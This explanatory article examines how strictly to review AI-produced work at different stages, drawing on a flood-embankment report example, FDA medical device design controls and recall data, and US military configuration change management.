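# Graduated review of AI-produced work, from draft to release

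## What are drafts, gates and releases, and why vary the review?

Graduated review means checking work more or less strictly according to how far along it is, or how much harm a mistake in it could do. Engineers, regulators and government analysts have long worked this way. It has become urgent for organisations that use AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), because agents produce code, documents and research faster than people can read them closely. One natural response is to check early drafts lightly and work that is about to be released strictly. Whether this is sound depends on where the serious mistakes arise and what a light check involves.

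### One report, from plan to release

Suppose a river authority has to rebuild the embankment that protects a town, and asks an AI agent for a technical report on how high to make it. The agent first writes a plan covering which river gauges and statistical method to use, and exactly what the report will answer. Then it drafts the calculations and text, discards several versions, and prepares a final report. The authority's board will use that report to choose a height and sign a building contract.

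Planning, drafting and finalising are *stages*, periods of work that each have their own purpose and rules for checking. A *gate* is a decision point that work must pass before the next stage may use it. A hydrologist's review of the plan is a gate if she has to approve the plan before the agent calculates anything, but not if she only gets a copy and may comment.

A *draft* is work that its makers may still change freely and that nobody else should rely on. *Release* is the act of making work available for others to rely on, which here means sending the report to the board. An agent's first draft can look as finished as its last, which is one reason to label drafts. Under the US Office of Management and Budget's bulletin on peer review of government science, printed in the Federal Register (2005), an agency that sends out a draft for review must attach a notice that it has not formally disseminated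 the document, and must discourage outside bodies from using it. Some software developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also mark their unfinished changes as drafts, to signal that the code is not yet stable.

*Verification* means checking whether a report meets its stated requirements, and *validation* means checking whether it serves its users' needs, which those requirements may have missed. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guide for officials who commission or produce analysis, uses the terms this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the difference with a car in its *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997). Road tests can verify that a design reaches the required miles per gallon, but validating it requires a sample of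 real drivers to use production cars and judge whether the fuel efficiency is good enough.

Suppose the flood report contains two errors. The plan specifies the height of a severe flood in today's climate, but the embankment will stand for sixty years and floods on this river are getting worse. This is a *premise error*, a mistake in the plan or requirements that carries over into later work. While drafting, the agent also copies one gauge reading in feet as though it were in metres. This is a *local error*, a mistake made in carrying out the plan, and anyone who compares the draft with the plan and its data can see it. Verification can catch the local error but not the premise error, because a report based on today's climate still matches the plan and its figures still agree with one another.

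The *catch rate* of a check is the share of the errors present that it finds. If a draft holds twenty errors and a reviewer finds fifteen, the catch rate is 75%. The other five *escape*, meaning they get past the stage at which somebody made them, and perhaps past release as well. The catch rate doesn't reflect how serious the missed errors are, so a review that catches 75% could still miss the error in the climate assumption. The Department for Education in England had such an escape when its own quality assurance missed an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25. It later commissioned and published an independent review, which the Government Analysis Function cites as a good example of openness about mistakes.

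### What makes a review light

*Review intensity*, meaning how demanding a check is, has at least five parts: who does it, how independently, on how much of the work, with what evidence, and whether the work must wait for the result. People tend to describe all of this with one word. The river authority might reasonably call both of the following reviews light.

| Part of the review | The hydrologist's review | The second agent's review |
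|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | An experienced specialist in rivers | Another copy of the AI model that wrote the report |
| How independently | She works elsewhere and had no hand in the report | Same model, same instructions, same files |
| How much of the work | The one-page plan | Every line of the draft |
| What evidence | Nothing beyond the plan itself | A source for each number and a rerun of each calculation |
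| Whether work waits | Yes, no calculation starts until she replies | No, drafting carries on |

Either review might take fifteen minutes of someone's time at the authority. The two differ on every row and would probably catch different problems. The hydrologist has a fair chance of asking about the next sixty years but cannot catch the reading in feet, because it does not exist yet. The second agent should find that reading, but it works from the same instructions as the first and may never question the plan. So a rule such as "drafts get light review" leaves most of the review unspecified until somebody fills in the rows.

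Independence is the hardest of the five to define. In the narrowest sense, according to the Federal Register bulletin, an independent reviewer is someone who was not involved in producing the draft, and for some documents that is not enough. A fresh copy of the model that wrote the draft meets this narrow test more or less on a technicality. British rules require the analyst and the "assurer" who formally checks the work to be different people, even for quick, simple analysis, although how separate they are may vary. Software companies are often laxer. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so its figures deserve some caution.

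If a draft arrives without evidence, the reviewer has to find it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written changes to code and distinguishes whether a change is correct from whether it is *reviewable*, meaning that it comes with enough context, test results and human ownership for a reviewer to use their time well. A correct change can still be very hard to review, and an incomplete one can be easy if its author explains the aim and admits what is uncertain. For the flood report, requiring the agent to link every figure to its source would make the review stricter in one respect but also quicker, because the reviewer would not have to search for the sources.

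### Why not check everything equally hard?

The most obvious reason to vary the review is that reviewers are short of time. Much of the current evidence comes from software, where a programmer proposes a change as a "pull request" that colleagues review before it joins the shared code. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* that more than 40% of September 2026 pull requests on GitHub, a large code-hosting site, began with an AI agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million requests that month.

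Human attention has not grown to match the volume of AI-produced work. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large multinational software company. Among those who could compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said easier. 47% said that they now more often review less thoroughly than they would like, while 19% reported the opposite. Developers who used AI for review reported no less trouble keeping up than others did, though the researchers suspect this may be because the most overloaded people turn to the tools first. If nobody decides which work needs strict review, reviewers will read less carefully whenever they are tired, however important the work is.

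A second reason is that many drafts are never used. Developers in the same study described using AI to try out designs quickly, and one objected to spending time on work that "will be iterated on 10 times". If the agent writes eight versions of the flood report and the authority keeps one, reading all eight closely is mostly wasted effort. An important exception is a premise error, which appears in all eight versions, so finding it in the first is worth at least as much as finding it in the last, and usually more.

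Errors also become more costly as work moves on, for two reasons that people often confuse. One is rework. The FDA calls it a "well-established fact" that design errors are cheaper to correct early, and gives the example of an x-ray machine whose exposure was controlled by software. Late in development, a risk analysis found several ways the machine could overexpose a patient, and the makers had to add an expensive independent back-up timer. The case shows that an error can become costly well before release, when no patient is yet involved, though one case cannot show how much early correction usually saves.

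Errors also do harm once people rely on the work. If the board signs a contract based on a wrong height, the wall may have to be rebuilt or the town may flood. Early review reduces rework, while strict review just before release keeps people from relying on errors, so the two aims may call for different schedules. If an agent can redo the whole report overnight, there is less reason to review early, but strict review before release matters just as much.

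Review also takes up reviewers' hours and delays action. The Federal Register bulletin exempts urgent health and safety findings because of that delay. For example, waiting for a review of a report on a weak embankment could leave the town behind it in danger for longer.

### Four policies

An organisation could give everything the same review. Newman and colleagues report that OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, both require a human to review every pull request, citing security and human responsibility. The software company StrongDM has the opposite rule and tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Such uniform rules spare everyone the job of deciding what is important, and nobody can avoid a strict check by calling the work minor. But when the volume of work multiplies and the number of reviewers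 does not, reviewers tend to skim everything.

Another policy is to let the agent draft freely and put one strict gate at the end. Nobody spends time reviewing drafts that will be discarded, and the reviewer judges the complete work rather than fragments. Some software teams seem to have adopted this policy without deciding to. Harjot Gill, who runs the company that sponsored the survey described by Kerner, says that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive, and that now "review is the only gate left". Gill sells review tools, so he has an interest in making this claim, but developers at Newman's company also report that code authors discuss design with them less in advance than they used to. With a single late gate, a mistaken premise may not be reviewed until everything has been built on it and the reviewer is under pressure to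 approve.

Reviewing plans early and checking results later addresses that worry directly. The Federal Register bulletin recommends this for risk assessments, with peers examining the choice of data and the specification of the model before the agency spends money running the model and "becomes invested in a specific approach". British guidance also places approval of the analytical plan in the design phase, before the analysis. For the flood report, this policy is the most likely to bring up the sixty years while the problem can still be fixed by changing one sentence. However, an expert has to be available at the start, and the agent may have to wait. Plans also change once work begins, so the approved plan can end up not matching the finished report.

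The last policy is to release first and correct fast. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product of about a million lines in five months, all of it written by AI agents. Agents reviewed one another's changes, human review was optional, and very few checks could block a change. Lopopolo reasons that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can attend to, and adds that the same practice would be irresponsible where output is low. High output does not seem to be enough, however. Fast correction also needs someone to notice the fault soon, a way to undo it, which a built embankment does not offer, and users who can tolerate it in the meantime. The product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, who had signed up for a trial version.

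### Stage and risk are different scales

All four policies are about when to review. How much harm a mistake would do is a separate question, though people often confuse the two, as when they say "it's only a draft". Grading by stage sets how strict a check is according to whether the work is a plan, a draft or a release. Grading by risk sets it according to how much harm an error would do and, usually, how likely an error is. For example, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta scores each code change for its chance of causing a failure and sends the riskier ones to people.

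The scales often move together, because others begin to rely on the work when it is released. But work can also rank low on one scale and high on the other. The plan for the flood report is at the earliest stage, yet a mistake in it could lead to a town being flooded. The authority's finished summary of its staff parking survey is a release, but hardly anyone would suffer if it were wrong. If reviewers went by stage alone, they would only glance at the plan but would audit the parking summary.

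Existing rules tend to base review on both stage and significance. The Federal Register bulletin requires review before an agency disseminates its findings, and sets stricter minimum requirements for "highly influential" assessments. The Government Analysis Function asks officials to weigh risk at every stage, considering factors such as how new the method is, how heavily the decision relies on the analysis, and how the public would be affected.

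Risk seems the better guide of the two, but it is harder to use. Anyone can see whether a report has gone to the board, whereas someone has to judge in advance how much harm an error in it would do, often before any reviewer has read it. Whoever wrote a plan with a sixty-year gap is poorly placed to rate that plan as dangerous.

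## How do medical device rules spread checks over a design?

A company that designs a pacemaker or a ventilator for the US market must follow *design controls*, which are rules on how it plans, checks and records a design from its first approved requirements onwards. For about twenty years, device regulation had no such rules. The FDA's 1978 manufacturing regulation covered how firms made, packed, stored and installed devices, so a firm could comply with it even if its product was badly designed.

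### Why the US added design controls

Many recalls in the 1980s, in which firms removed or corrected devices already on the market, resulted from design errors. *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), counted 1,635 recalls in fiscal years 1983 to 1988. The FDA attributed nearly three quarters of these to problems with design and production. It then studied voluntary recalls from October 1983 to September 1989 and traced about 44% of the quality problems behind them to errors designed into devices ranging from patient chair lifts to pacemakers. Adequate design controls might have prevented these problems, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996). Design errors also accounted for over 90% of software-related device failures in recalls from 1983 to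 1991, generally because nobody had validated the software before routine production.

A design error is a premise error for the factory. Every unit can match the drawings and still have the flaw, so stricter factory inspection would have done little about that 44%.

Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over design in the Safe Medical Devices Act of November 1990, and the agency took six years to write the rule. About 280 people and groups commented on its 1993 proposal, and about 175 on a working draft in 1995. The final rule took effect on 1 June 1997. For one more year, inspectors told firms about shortcomings in their design controls but took no action over them.

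The current version, the Quality Management System Regulation, took effect on 2 February 2026. It replaces most of the FDA's own wording with a reference to ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, which covers design in clause 7.3. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), which introduced the change, describes the old and new requirements as "substantially similar" when taken as a whole. The FDA's 1996 explanations are therefore still the best guide to the reasoning, except on one point about reviewers.

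Design controls apply to all medium-risk and high-risk devices and to a few low-risk ones, such as surgeons' gloves and anything automated with software, but not to tongue depressors. The checks a firm must carry out on its own work depend largely on the stage of that work. The law bars the FDA from using design controls to judge whether a design is safe or effective, so its inspectors look at whether the firm has sound procedures and follows them. The FDA separately assesses many devices before they go on sale.

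### One device, nine elements

Design controls have nine elements: planning, input, output, review, verification, validation, transfer, changes and the design file. In the FDA training slides *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, Tartal illustrates them with an unnamed device, starting from the idea that it should be "portable".

In *planning*, the firm sets out the stages of the work, the main risks, who is responsible for what, and when reviews will happen. The plan may change as the design develops, but someone has to review and approve the updates. The FDA advises firms to plan more reviews for tasks involving new technology than for routine ones. It also advises them to expect reviews to find problems and to leave time to fix them, because pressure to meet schedules has contributed to many design defects that injured people.

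*Design input* means the approved requirements. "Portable" may be adequate in a marketing memo, but it is not yet a design input, because an engineer cannot test it without knowing how heavy the device may be or whether it must survive rain and being dropped. The firm in the example decides that a user will carry the device and specifies a weight of 3 lb ± 1 kg. Since a kilogram is about 2.2 lb, the mixed units would allow the device to weigh anything from 0.8 to 5.2 lb. Somebody notices the error, and the firm changes the requirement to 3 lb ± 1 lb.

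The FDA calls developing a solid foundation of requirements the most important design control activity, and says this stage can take up to 30% of the project's time for complex devices. Firms may leave a number "to be determined" as long as they state the requirement itself, which lets reviewers see a gap they could miss if the whole requirement were left out.

*Design output* is the result of a stage of design work. Here it is a device that weighs 3.2 lb on a calibrated scale, and the documents a factory needs to manufacture it. On larger projects, engineers produce output in layers. They turn the requirements into a high-level specification, verify it against those requirements, and then use it as the input for more detailed specifications. They repeat this down to the individual parts, comparing each layer with the one above before building on it.

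At the *design review*, the team realises that lifeguards, beach patrols and the Coast Guard will use the device at sea, where they already carry other equipment. The device still meets its original requirement, but that requirement no longer suits the job, so the team adds another that the device must fit into a particular emergency bag. Weighing the device could not have revealed this premise error.

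For *verification*, the team obtains samples of the bag and confirms that the 3-by-2-by-1-inch device fits into a packed one and adds 2 to 4 lb. For *validation*, the firm puts production units into bags that Coast Guard personnel use at several locations. The personnel report that the extra weight is negligible and that having the device in the bag is important.

*Transfer* turns the design into production specifications and confirms that the factory can meet them. The device in the teaching example ought to fail at this stage, because an object of that size weighing 3.2 lb would be denser than lead. Each figure can meet its own requirement even when the combination is close to impossible, so it helps to have someone from manufacturing look at the whole design.

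Later the firm decides that the device should fit into the pocket of a life vest. Under the rules on *changes*, it revises the input and the drawings, verifies that production units fit the pocket, tests them in real conditions and approves the change before putting it into effect. The *design file* contains these records or lists where they are. To illustrate the file's value, the FDA describes a feeding pump that behaved erratically, apparently because of its software. The manufacturer had no copy of the source code, which a contractor had kept after a dispute. Every known unit was eventually recalled and destroyed.

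### Who sits on a design review?

Under the 1996 rule, a design review had to include representatives of all the functions concerned with the design stage under review, at least one person with no direct responsibility for that stage, and any specialists needed. Some commenters thought the proposal allowed only people without design responsibility to conduct a review, which small companies called impractical. The FDA replied that it had never intended this. One person without direct responsibility would be enough to give an "objective view", and the designers could also take part.

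Reviews include an outsider because people too close to a design may overlook its errors. An engineer who decided months ago that 3 lb counts as portable is unlikely to reopen the question. The outsider may work for the same company but should not have been significantly involved in the work under review. According to the FDA, reviewers also need technical competence at least comparable to the developers', so a small firm may have to hire a consultant. One small manufacturer asked for an exemption, arguing that reviews exist to uncover communication problems that small companies don't have. The FDA refused because reviews are meant to check the design against its requirements and its users' needs, and a small firm can get those wrong too.

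Even an independent reviewer may not speak up. The FDA warns that review meetings tend to become adversarial, with designers defending their reputations and reviewers scoring points. Clinicians invited to represent users are often reluctant to ask probing questions in that atmosphere. The agency suggests agreeing on ground rules at the start and using the first part of the meeting to find problems, not solve them. Having reviewers approve the documents separately avoids the quarrel but loses the discussion, so the FDA would reserve this for simple, well-defined designs.

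The regulation now in force no longer explicitly requires an independent member. Under ISO 13485, a review must include representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, and the FDA told commenters in 2024 that manufacturers may choose the individuals. The FDA also referred to "the important contribution of independent review" and said that a successful system would take a similar approach to the old one. Greenlight Guru's *QMSR*, a guide from a company that sells quality software to device makers, advises firms to treat independent review as something the FDA still expects. That seems prudent, but an expectation is weaker than a written requirement, so the 1996 text is the better model for anyone who wants to copy the independent reviewer.

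The FDA gives the usual sequence as verification, review, validation, review. Verification comes first so that reviewers can use the test results to decide whether the design is ready for the next step. Validation follows successful verification because a trial with users reveals little about a design if the device doesn't meet its specification. At the second review, reviewers check whether the validation was complete and address any mistaken assumptions about users that it revealed. In practice the activities overlap, and a simple design or minor upgrade may need only one review at the end.

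### The argument over early changes

The FDA's clearest explanation of how it meant to spread the checks is in its 1996 replies to industry. Several commenters said that controlling all design changes was unnecessary and would inhibit innovation. Several also proposed that firms document only the changes they made after validation and transfer to full-scale production. Under that proposal, firms could have changed a design without documenting the changes almost until release.

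Industry had a reasonable case. Designers discard most of their early ideas, and records of discarded ideas rarely help anyone. If each change needs a form and a signature, a designer may keep a mediocre solution to avoid the paperwork for a better one. Recall statistics would not show this harm, because a device that could have been better is not defective. One commenter added that requiring a plan with complete test criteria before design begins ignores how creative work happens. Others pointed out that the idea for a device rarely comes from the manufacturer, which may join only late in development.

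The FDA accepted much of this. It exempted research, concept development and feasibility studies, agreed that plans would change, and said it did not expect records of all the changes proposed in the very early stages. Control over changes would start at the design review that approves the initial design inputs. From then on, a firm must document every change, review it, verify or validate it, and approve it.

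The evaluation and paperwork for a design change should be "in direct proportion to the significance of the change". For example, a new sterilisation process for a catheter needs validation, but adding chromium to a surgical instrument may need only a chemical analysis to verify it. The FDA says that most changes happen early, before extensive validation, and need only a simple inspection. This approach depends on someone judging significance correctly, and the makers of one ventilator valve had to recall it after a change they considered minor.

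The FDA refused to wait until after validation and transfer, replying that "the safety and effectiveness of devices cannot be proven by final inspection or testing." If a fault appears once in every 10,000 uses, a firm that tries the finished device 300 times has about a 97% chance of not seeing it. Tests also cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include. The FDA thought that even validation could not give enough assurance of a proper design for some devices, especially those with extensive software, so it put every software-automated device under design controls.

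The agency also wanted the records because a history of changes helps investigators find out why a device failed and helps later designers avoid the same mistake. A firm that starts its records after transfer has no account of the decisions that shaped the product.

These are good arguments against relying on a final test, but they do not settle whether recording every change after approval of the inputs is worthwhile. The FDA's replies contain no measurements of the errors prevented or the improvements lost. The FDA responded to the worry about innovation by moving the starting point and scaling the effort, which probably removes much of the burden but not all of it.

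### Many gates and a final test on the real product

When a commenter asked what "release" meant, the FDA answered that a firm can release design output to the next phase at various points defined in its plan, and must review and approve the output each time. In device design, then, the release to production is the last of several. Approval of an earlier release lets other engineers build on the work but does not make it available to patients.

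Other commenters feared that no part could go into production until the entire design was finished. The FDA said that it had not intended this, and that firms could start as long as the specifications they sent to production had already been approved, verified and validated. The FDA describes the simplified sequence of stages as useful for introducing the controls but of limited use in practice, because the makers of complex devices usually develop the product and its production process together. A company may begin making a component with a long lead time while the rest of the design is still under way. If the final review then finds a defect, the company has to correct units it has already built. Such projects usually need a matrix of reviews and approvals that covers each component and then the complete product.

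The FDA allowed firms to use prototypes in clinical studies if they had verified the prototypes' safety as far as feasible, but not for final validation. It reasoned that a prototype seldom matches the product that people will buy. Skilled staff usually build prototypes under better-controlled conditions than a factory offers. Manufacturers then alter the design to make production easier, and those changes can affect how the device works or how people handle it.

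Final validation therefore has to use early production units, or equivalents, under actual or simulated conditions of use. A firm that uses equivalents must document how their manufacture differs from normal production and justify relying on them. A separate check, process validation, covers whether the factory can keep making good units. The FDA mentions firms that had their best assembly workers build the test units, which can hide manufacturing problems. It also describes how a test can miss a packaging fault. Some packaging materials cause static discharges that damage electronics, but if an engineer carries the device to the test site in a briefcase, the problem may go unnoticed until the device is on sale.

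Under the prototype rule, a firm must test the product itself, however thoroughly it has tested a prototype. Early and late checks provide different evidence, so strict checks at one stage cannot make up for weak checks at the other.

### Where the freedom ends

The effect of the 1996 replies is easiest to see by following a change through the life of a design.

| When the firm makes the change | What it must record | What it must do first |
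|---|---|---|
| Research and very early design | Nothing | Nothing under design controls |
| After approval of the design inputs | Every change | Review, verify or validate, and approve, often by simple inspection |
| After release to production | Every change | The same steps, with validation more important |

Designers are free of control only in the first row. Nearly all the detailed design work happens after the inputs are approved, so it is done under control. Device regulation therefore does not support a policy of leaving drafts alone and checking the final product, though it sometimes appeals as a precedent to people who want that policy. For the flood report, control would begin when the river authority approved the one-page plan, before the agent had drafted anything.

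Designers can still change the requirements after approval. The FDA considers it almost inevitable that verification will uncover discrepancies and lead to changes. It cares less about the number of changes than about how thoroughly the firm handles them and tells everyone affected, although extensive rework suggests that the firm put too little effort into the original requirements.

The weakness is that the firm chooses when to approve its inputs, so a company that disliked the controls could keep calling its work research. The FDA acknowledges that some manufacturers have difficulty deciding where research ends. However, Tartal lists the points by which design controls must have started, including the start of a clinical evaluation and an application to market the device. The FDA justified the first of these in 1996 by arguing that a firm that waited until its clinical studies were complete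 would be too late to benefit from the controls. Even with these limits, a firm can do a lot of work before anything counts as a controlled change.

### Have design controls reduced recalls?

Design is still one of the main causes of medical device recalls. The FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report FY2003 to FY2012* (2014) lists the most frequent causes as design, software, and materials or components that did not meet specifications. The agency thought that addressing these could prevent as many as 400 recalls a year. Failures of device and software design caused 36% of recalls in fiscal years 2010 to 2012, according to *Medical Device Recalls Increased 97% Over Past 10 Years* in Becker's Hospital Review. Design was also the most common cause, at 31.4%, in a study of 137 cardiovascular device recalls between 2013 and 2022, all in the FDA's most serious class, reported by Healio (2024).

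These figures, 44%, 36% and 31%, do not establish a decline because they measure different things. The first is a share of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls, the second is a share of all recalls, and the third covers only the most serious recalls in one branch of medicine. A share can also fall just because other causes have grown.

On a crude comparison, the yearly number of design-related recalls more than tripled between the 1980s and 2010–2012, even though design's share of all recalls fell by about a fifth. GAO's total works out at roughly 270 recalls a year in the 1980s, of which 44%, or about 120, were design-related. The FDA's counts for 2010 to 2012 average about 1,110 a year, of which 36%, or about 400, were design-related.

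That is not good evidence that the controls failed, because the number of recalls depends heavily on reporting. Annual recalls rose by 97% between 2003 and 2012, from 604 to 1,190, and the FDA attributes most of the rise to better reporting. When it excluded radiology devices and firms its inspectors had cited for reporting problems, the increase was 27%. Recalls had also jumped after a new reporting rule in December 1984, and in 1989 GAO could not tell whether the cause was the rule, more complex devices or closer surveillance. The blog Health Law Advisor also points out that a company that aims for fewer recalls may leave bad products on the market.

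A better test would compare similar devices designed with and without the controls, or at least count design-related recalls per device on the market before and after 1997. None of these studies does either. The first comparison would be hard to make now, because the rule applied to every medium-risk and high-risk device at about the same time, leaving no similar devices exempt. The evidence that design controls reduced design-related recalls is therefore weak, and support for them comes mostly from the original diagnosis and engineering judgement.

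More recent figures show that many faults get past the controls. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that 35.2% of a group of high-risk devices had been recalled by July 2025, a median of 2.6 years after approval. About 72% of the recalls had causes that dated from before the device went on sale, with design among the most common, so those faults had got past both the manufacturers' own gates and the FDA's assessment.

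## How does engineering decide how much review a change needs?

Device makers must review each design change in proportion to its significance, but somebody has to judge that significance, usually before anyone has tested the change. Engineers who build aircraft, weapons and other complicated equipment have a more explicit procedure, called *configuration management*. They record which version of a design is approved, sort proposed changes into classes, and send the more serious ones to a board. According to Yoder's *Configuration Change Management* (2012), the US Department of Defense introduced it in the 1960s because its contractors could not build a second unit identical to the first. A new contractor often had to work backwards from a finished unit to work out the design.

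### Working and released drawings

An engineering drawing is normally in one of two states. Designers can edit a *working revision* without anyone's signature, but nobody may buy or make parts from it. The factory and purchasing department may use a *released revision*, but designers can change it only through a *change order*, a signed instruction that specifies the exact change.

In *How is everyone handling the approval of document be released to production?*, a discussion on the Eng-Tips forum, an engineer posting as James7443 describes a system in which a drawing's status determines how much review it needs. Working drawings carry an X and a number, while released drawings carry a letter and the number of the order that released them. A machinist who sees X3 on a drawing knows not to cut metal from it. Designers need no approval for a working drawing, but release requires signatures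 from quality assurance, production, purchasing, engineering and the engineering manager. Designers can edit this freely only because working drawings may not be used for production. A mistake in one does little harm as long as nobody has ordered steel from it.

Some of James7443's colleagues wanted to drop every signature from outside design engineering. They argued that approval took too long, and later that the other departments added nothing to a first release. James7443 answered with a series of drawings that those departments had rejected for errors or missing information, and the colleagues then gave another reason. We have only James7443's side of the dispute, but the rejections suggest that people who buy and build parts notice things that designers miss. Most of the engineers who replied favoured keeping the wider sign-off. One recalled a defence firm where only engineering and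 sometimes the customer approved drawings. The process there was different because the drawings were essentially separate from the firm's own factory.

A team can limit who may alter a drawing without limiting who may report problems with it. Another engineer in the discussion distinguishes a change request, such as "please fix this problem", from a change order, such as "drill two holes here". That engineer would accept requests against any drawing, including preliminary ones, and reserve the strict sign-off for production.

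### What counts as the approved version?

A *baseline* is an approved version that people can change only through a formal procedure. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Standard Process for Configuration Change Management (CCM)* (2024) distinguishes three baselines. The functional baseline describes what the whole system must do, the allocated baseline divides those requirements among the system's parts, and the product baseline contains the drawings, code and other details needed to build the system. Projects usually approve the functional baseline well before the others, so changes to the requirements must go through the formal procedure while most of the drawings are still working revisions. In the flood report, the approved plan would be the first baseline.

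*MIL-HDBK-61A*, the US military's 2001 handbook on configuration management, defines *engineering release* as the act that makes a document available for its intended use and puts it under change procedures. The Department of Defense (2020) has since revised the handbook, which gives guidance and cannot serve as a contract requirement. A released document has not necessarily reached the customer. Contractors often release several increasingly detailed versions to their own departments first, so a drawing may be at revision G when the government first receives it for approval. The handbook advises officials never to ask the contractor to relabel that drawing as the first version, because the earlier history may matter later.

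Control over changes tightens as a project advances. Early on, it mainly ensures that everyone is reading the same version and knows when a change is coming. The procedure becomes formal once full development begins. *Configuration Management within the Digital Engineering Environment (DEE)* (Systems and Proposal Engineering Company, 2024) gives an example for a set of requirements. After the preliminary design review, which examines the outline of a design, engineers need approval to change a requirement's name, number, description or rationale. After the critical design review, which examines the detail, they also need approval to change how requirements relate to one another.

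*MIL-HDBK-61A* warns against dividing a system into too many separately controlled items and fixing their specifications at the start of development. Each item needs its own reviews, tests and paperwork, and the contractor loses freedom to solve problems quickly or improve the design. But with too few items, each becomes so complicated that managers cannot follow its progress. The handbook provides a checklist and advises that fewer items are generally better, but it gives no formula for the right number.

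### One change, step by step

Suppose a contractor wants to redesign an electronic circuit card in an aircraft. The new card does the same job as the old one, but the government's automatic test equipment needs different software to test it. The example comes from *MIL-HDBK-61A*, and the steps and times below come from the Air Force process.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The contractor describes and justifies the new card, and the programme office decides whether to pursue it | 3 days |
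| Formal proposal | The contractor sets out the change in full, including its effect on the test equipment | 30 days |
| Impact assessment | Specialists assess cybersecurity and airworthiness | 7 days each |
| Change class | Officials assign a class and confirm that they agree on it | 3 days |
| Staff review | Staff from areas such as logistics, training, production and finance comment | 20 days |
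| Board decision | The board considers the proposal, and its chair approves, rejects or defers it | 21 days |
| Order | The chair signs a directive, and the office notifies the contractor | 1 day |
| Implementation | Contracting staff amend the contract, and the contractor makes the change | No set limit |
| Verification | Officials obtain evidence that the change is in place and update the documents | 30 days |

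The time allowed for each step, from receipt of the formal proposal to the chair's decision, adds up to about 60 days if the steps run one after another. The Center's target for that period is 90 days. For changes that cannot wait that long, *MIL-HDBK-61A* describes separate priorities, with roughly 48 hours for the technical decision on an emergency change and 30 days for an urgent one. Urgency is graded separately from change class, so a serious change can also be urgent.

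The chair of the board decides after hearing the members' advice, without a vote. The chair is normally the programme manager, who can commit the money a change will need. *MIL-HDBK-61A* suggests checking that members can record their agreement or disagreement before the decision. Leaving the decision to the chair makes one person answerable for the result, but it also allows the person responsible for cost and schedule to overrule a specialist.

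Even after the board approves the card, the contractor cannot start until the contract has changed. Officials also have to decide which aircraft will get the new card. Fitting it during production just replaces one part with another, but retrofitting an aircraft already in service means paying for both cards and the labour of swapping them. If the contractor only needs to depart from the design for a few units or a limited time, it can ask for a *variance*, which leaves the baseline unchanged.

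Verification covers the documents as well as the product. The Systems and Proposal Engineering Company recommends comparing a log of all changes since the baseline with the list of approved changes, then reversing any that were not approved. This comparison can find unreported changes, which a review of submitted proposals would miss.

Everyone whose work a change affects also has to hear about it. In the FDA's imaginary example of the usual failure, Jon and Marie agree on a change but neglect to tell Pat. Factories commonly attach a copy of the change order to every controlled copy of the old drawing until someone can revise the drawing. But telling people after the decision may be too late to help. At the engineering company Yoder studied, engineers prepared a complete package for each change before purchasing and manufacturing staff saw it. Major changes often required suppliers to modify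 their tools, and suppliers found out too late. The company paid for scrapped parts, built obsolete ones and shipped products late.

### Class I and Class II

The *change class* determines whether a proposal goes through all of this. US military practice has two, Class I and Class II, which the industry standard EIA-649 calls major and minor. Civil aviation makes a similar distinction, and Yoder explains that a minor change under its rules has no effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything else that bears on whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Engineers often use "form, fit and function" as a shorthand test, asking whether the change alters a part's shape, size or weight, how it joins other parts, or what it does.

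The military definitions of major and minor changes are not fully settled. EIA-649-1, the version of the standard written for defence contracts, defined a minor change but not a major one, and referred readers to the instructions on a government form. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring of EIA-649-1* (2015) added a definition of a major change for that Air Force organisation's contracts. The line between the two classes differs across that document, the older handbook and the current Air Force process.

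| Definition | Class I, or major | Class II, or minor |
|---|---|---|
| *MIL-HDBK-61A*, 2001 | Affects an approved requirement, or affects approved documents together with cost, warranties or contract milestones, or affects approved product documents together with matters such as safety, compatibility, training or units already delivered | Any other change to approved documents |
| Space and Missile Systems Center, 2015 | Affects approved requirements, any baseline, compatibility, any of 21 listed matters from weight to staffing, or cost and delivery | Administrative or documentation clarifications and corrections |
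| Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, 2024 | Affects function, performance or interchangeability | Has little or no significant effect on these |

A small physical change with no obvious effect on performance could easily be Class II under the 2024 definition. It would almost certainly be Class I under the 2015 definition, which limits Class II to little more than corrections to paperwork.

A change's class depends partly on whose consent it needs, as well as on how dangerous it is. Under *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a harmless change to an approved document is Class I if it raises the contract price, because the government has to agree to pay. When a contract specifies only performance, the contractor may alter its detailed drawings without a government decision as long as the product still performs as required and the change does not affect the government's equipment or support. An organisation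 that copied these classes only to catch errors would probably want to separate the question of consent from how much harm a mistake could do.

### Who assigns the class?

The party proposing a change usually decides how much review it needs by assigning it a class. Under *MIL-HDBK-61A*, the contractor or other originator assigns the class unless the contract names a government representative to do it. An older standard, *MIL STD- Configuration Control*, also had the originator set the class before submitting the proposal. The Space and Missile Systems Center's text likewise tells the supplier to label a change minor if it does not meet the criteria for a major one.

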